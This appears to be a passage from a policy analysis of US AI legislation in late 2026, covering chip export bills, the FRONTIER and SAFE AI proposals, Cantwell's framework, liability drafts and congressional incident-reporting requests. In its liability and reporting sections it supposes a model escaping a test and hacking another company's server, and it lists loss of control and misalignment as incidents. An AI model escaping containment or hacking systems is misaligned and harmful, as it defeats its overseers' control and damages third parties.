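| AI OVERWATCH Act | Rep. Brian Mast (R), Sens. Jim Banks (R) and Elizabeth Warren (D) | Bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China, give Congress more control over export licenses, and limit Chinese companies' remote use of chips abroad |
| Chip Security Act | Reps. Bill Huizenga (R) and Bill Foster (D) | Require a way to track advanced AI chips sent abroad |
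| MATCH Act | Sen. Pete Ricketts (R) | Press allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China, then extend US controls to foreign companies |

All three bills had support before the scandal over Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act 42 to 2 in January 2026, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). The Senate's version of the NDAA already contained all three by early November.

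The White House and Nvidia had been the main obstacles. In late 2025, Nvidia, with White House support, led a lobbying campaign that got Banks's GAIN AI Act dropped from that year's defense bill. The act would have given American buyers first claim on advanced AI chips. Soon after, the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips, one generation behind Blackwell, to approved Chinese customers. David Sacks then publicly opposed the AI OVERWATCH Act.

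Nvidia and the administration's licensing decisions both came under attack in November 2026. Huang resigned on November 12, four days after admitting to an affair with the former Megaspeed executive suspected of spying for China. The board reinstated him after Trump and Vice President Vance pressed its directors. Mast released records showing that by May 11 the Commerce Department had approved sales of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers. Alibaba could buy 75,000 of them and Tencent twice as many, and the Pentagon now lists both as Chinese military companies. Lau and colleagues reported that none of the chips had shipped by May 11 and that Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China.

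The records matter more to the argument for the bills than the affair does, because they show what the administration was prepared to allow, regardless of what Huang knew about the woman. But the affair made Nvidia a much less effective lobbyist. On December 1, Huang answered House members' questions behind closed doors for nearly 12 hours. According to Representative Gregory Meeks, Huang accepted that some of Nvidia's chips had ended up in China.

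The election and Huang's admission came in the same week, so their effects are hard to separate. Lawmakers and analysts credited both in Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*. The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* adds that Republican leaders had a reason to settle the terms before Democrats took over. By then, Johnson saw a growing consensus for restrictions, and Thune thought new limits were highly probable.

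Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the sponsors the last approval they needed on Thursday, December 3, shortly before his committee questioned Huang in public. House and Senate leaders had already agreed, and people familiar with the talks told Eastland the final text could come out within days. Both chambers still had to pass the defense bill, and Trump had to sign it. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century.

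Trump had not endorsed the three bills, but his administration had helped shape two of them, and he has often said that China should not get Blackwell chips. To stop the bills, he would have to veto the defense bill. He vetoed an earlier defense bill in December 2020, for other reasons, and Congress overrode him.

Late changes softened the MATCH Act, which would now require companies such as the Dutch manufacturer ASML to get American permission to service restricted machines in China. An earlier version would have banned the work. Lau and colleagues described a permanent version of the chip ban, while Eastland later reported that it would last at least 18 months.

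Opponents argue that shutting Nvidia out of China gives its Chinese rival Huawei a protected home market where it can improve its chips. This objection is serious for the AI OVERWATCH Act but weaker for the MATCH Act, which would make it harder for Huawei's suppliers to get the machines they need. Nvidia and other companies had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. Nvidia weakened that argument when it announced, days before the hearing, that it would require some overseas customers to use its own tracking software.

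The AI OVERWATCH Act may also give Congress less control than it appears to. The version the House committee approved would let Congress block a license through a joint resolution. The President can veto a joint resolution, so stopping a sale he wanted could again require a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

None of the three bills would require OpenAI or Anthropic to test a model or report a model's escape, but the bills might ease some Republicans' fear that US safety rules would give China the lead in AI.

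### What else could pass before January

Safety bills had made much less progress in the lame-duck session. Jay Obernolte had hoped for a December floor vote on the FRONTIER Act, but that looked unlikely while his co-sponsor, Lori Trahan, was still rewriting the bill. Congress also had to meet the December 11 funding deadline.

On November 9, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on federal permits that would also protect electricity customers from costs that data centers cause, according to Crowell & Moring. As in September, a bill about electricity was easier to advance than one about what AI models can do.

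### Trahan's new bill and Obernolte's choice

The FRONTIER Act began as a trade between Obernolte and Trahan, who each needed the other. Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would support a bill overriding state AI laws before he persuaded Trahan, according to a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI). Trahan wrote that the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos model had motivated her. Hendrix (2026) reported in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that Ted Lieu and the other co-chairs of the House Democrats' AI commission said Obernolte and Trahan's June draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue."

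Trahan needed a Republican partner to advance a bill in a Republican House, but from January she will not need one to pass a bill there. Her new version would use floor preemption, expand incident reporting, and require disclosure and audits when companies use AI systems to build new models with little human involvement. Politico reported that she might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes, according to Lau and colleagues.

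Representative Obernolte has lost little by holding out so far, because the changes remove most of what he wanted from the deal. Some Democrats may also prefer the old version. Scott Peters of California, one of its original sponsors, praised it in a release from Obernolte's office for setting uniform standards in place of 50 different state ones.

Trahan can pass the bill in the House without either man's vote. The Senate is harder, because floor preemption would not fix the patchwork of state laws in the way Cruz wants. If Trahan passes the bill in the House with only Democratic votes, she may have to restore some preemption later to win the votes of four Republican senators.

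But another Republican has accepted the idea. On November 19, Celeste Maloy of Utah joined Democrats Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia in releasing an outline of the SAFE AI Act. The act would require frontier developers to have safety frameworks and report incidents, with civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling," and Maloy said it would leave room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards (Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

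Maloy's support is the best evidence so far that floor preemption does not drive away every Republican. It fits the states' rights argument that Republicans in Utah and elsewhere made against the 2025 moratorium. But she has endorsed only an outline. Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking advice on the text, which will determine how much the federal government could demand.

### Cantwell's principles and a right to sue

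Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Cruz held the Senate talks in September without Cantwell, but they will need her to schedule a markup once she becomes chair in January.

Cantwell has released a framework with six principles. It calls for enforceable safety standards written by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), independent audits before a model's release, and mandatory incident reports, according to an analysis in the National Law Review. The FRONTIER Act would instead have companies write their own safety frameworks. Under Cantwell's framework, reportable incidents would include loss of control over AI agents, failures of critical safeguards and unsafe recursive self-improvement, according to Crowell & Moring. Cruz objected in September to Mark Warner's plan for a safety board with power to set standards, so he may well object to Cantwell's framework too.

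Trahan has also written a discussion draft, the CLAIM Act, that would make a developer liable when its AI system causes harm by doing something that would be illegal for a person to do. If a model escaped from a test and broke into another company's server, that company could sue the model's developer in federal court, because a human hacker who did the same would be breaking the law. The company could also sue under state law, because the draft would not displace state claims.

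A right to sue gives developers a financial reason to be careful without requiring an agency to understand every model. But it only helps people who find out what happened to them, and none of the published safety bills would guarantee that they do. Lawsuits are also a poor remedy for a disaster that costs more than the developer is worth.

The idea has some Republican support. Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, have proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would also let victims of hacking by AI agents sue developers and operators. Letting victims sue fits Hawley's distrust of technology companies better than a system of private auditors would.

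### The 48-hour request

Without waiting for new laws, Democratic committee leaders in the House have asked five frontier AI companies to report safety incidents, including cases of misalignment (when a model pursues aims its developers did not intend), to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, according to the National Law Review. The FRONTIER Act would allow one more day for a critical incident.

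A company that discovered an escape would have 48 hours to tell Congress, but only if it chose to honor the request. After January, a committee chair could subpoena records of past incidents, but a lasting duty to report future ones would still require a law. The request may still be useful because members would learn which companies cooperate before deciding what to make compulsory.

AI safety will have to compete with other topics for investigation. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) collects lawmakers' promises to investigate. Most of its entries for late November are about Nvidia. Others concern the government's use of surveillance technology and Google's treatment of schools that turn off its AI tools.

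### A caucus, but perhaps no committee

The AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which George Whitesides, Nathaniel Moran and Beyer launched on November 19, started with 29 members. Eight of them, including Moran, were Republicans, and three of those Republicans were from Utah, according to the member list in Whitesides' *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (2026). The caucus plans to endorse existing bipartisan bills and write new ones.

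*Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) called the number of Republicans in the caucus notable because the White House opposes AI regulation. More Republicans joined the caucus than signed Beyer's September letter asking for action, but their share was about the same as on the letter, which three Republicans and seven Democrats signed. Members also have not committed to a policy. The caucus includes both Greg Casar, who wants to ban superintelligence, and Obernolte, so it may struggle to endorse anything ambitious.

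Some senators want a more formal body. In September, Ruben Gallego and Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, asked Thune and Schumer for a bipartisan select committee on AI. Luján wrote that AI "does not fit neatly within a single policy lane" and that temporary task forces could not build lasting expertise (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). In November, John Hickenlooper made the same request of both candidates for Democratic leader.

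The senators who would lose some control over AI were less keen. Cruz said that taking the issue away from existing committees "makes no sense." Ron Wyden of Oregon, who will lead the Finance Committee, wanted to see the details, and Sanders did not immediately endorse the idea, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. Chris Van Hollen, who wanted a joint House-Senate committee, lost the leadership election on December 1 to Schumer, who had not taken a position. Lau and colleagues wrote that Jeffries had declined to rule out a select panel in the House, but that Semafor reported some incoming chairs were lobbying against one.

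Luján tried to reassure the chairs by saying his committee would "complement, not displace" theirs. That concession weakens the proposal, because his committee would hold hearings and make recommendations while Cantwell and the other chairs would still decide whether a bill advanced. Like the 2023 forums, it might teach senators about AI without producing a law.

### Has the election made cross-party work easier?

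Passage will be easier in the Senate because Democrats will need far fewer Republican votes to end debate. Cruz also has a stronger reason to negotiate, because he can no longer get any preemption through the Senate without Democrats. He said after the election that he hoped to see the parties "finding common ground on addressing catastrophic risk."

Some Republicans have also become more willing to criticize Trump over technology. Senator John Curtis of Utah demanded to know who in the government had told Nvidia's board to take Huang back, and Fitzpatrick wanted everyone involved to testify. That dispute is about China and a possible spy, so it does not show how either man would vote on testing frontier models. The National Law Review suggests that heavy losses could make Republicans reconsider their resistance to AI rules more generally, but no party leader had announced such a change by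 early December.

In the House, the new majority gives both parties less reason to compromise. The clearest example is Trahan's rewrite of the most developed bipartisan bill, which began to lose its Republican author within weeks of the election. Progressive Democrats also want more than Republicans are likely to accept. Yassamin Ansari called for a pause on advanced AI the day after the vote. Ro Khanna plans a bill that would forbid models capable of recursive self-improvement until safeguards exist, with criminal penalties for some company employees. Lofgren expects politicization to make AI legislation trickier than bills on quantum computing or fusion, according to FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’*.

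But Republican control also hindered cooperation. In 2025, Johnson refused to revive the bipartisan task force on AI, and Democrats set up their own commission, according to MS NOW's *Progressive critics raise flags about House Democrats’ AI panel’s conflicts*. A Democratic Speaker who gave Obernolte or Moran a real role in writing a bill would offer Republicans more than Democrats got from Johnson.

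If Democrats can't find the votes to override a veto, they can try to attach a modest safety measure to the next defense bill, as the sponsors of the chip legislation did. Adam Smith, a Washington Democrat, is in line to chair the House Armed Services Committee and would help negotiate the bill. But it probably wouldn't be final until late 2027, when presidential candidates will already be campaigning.
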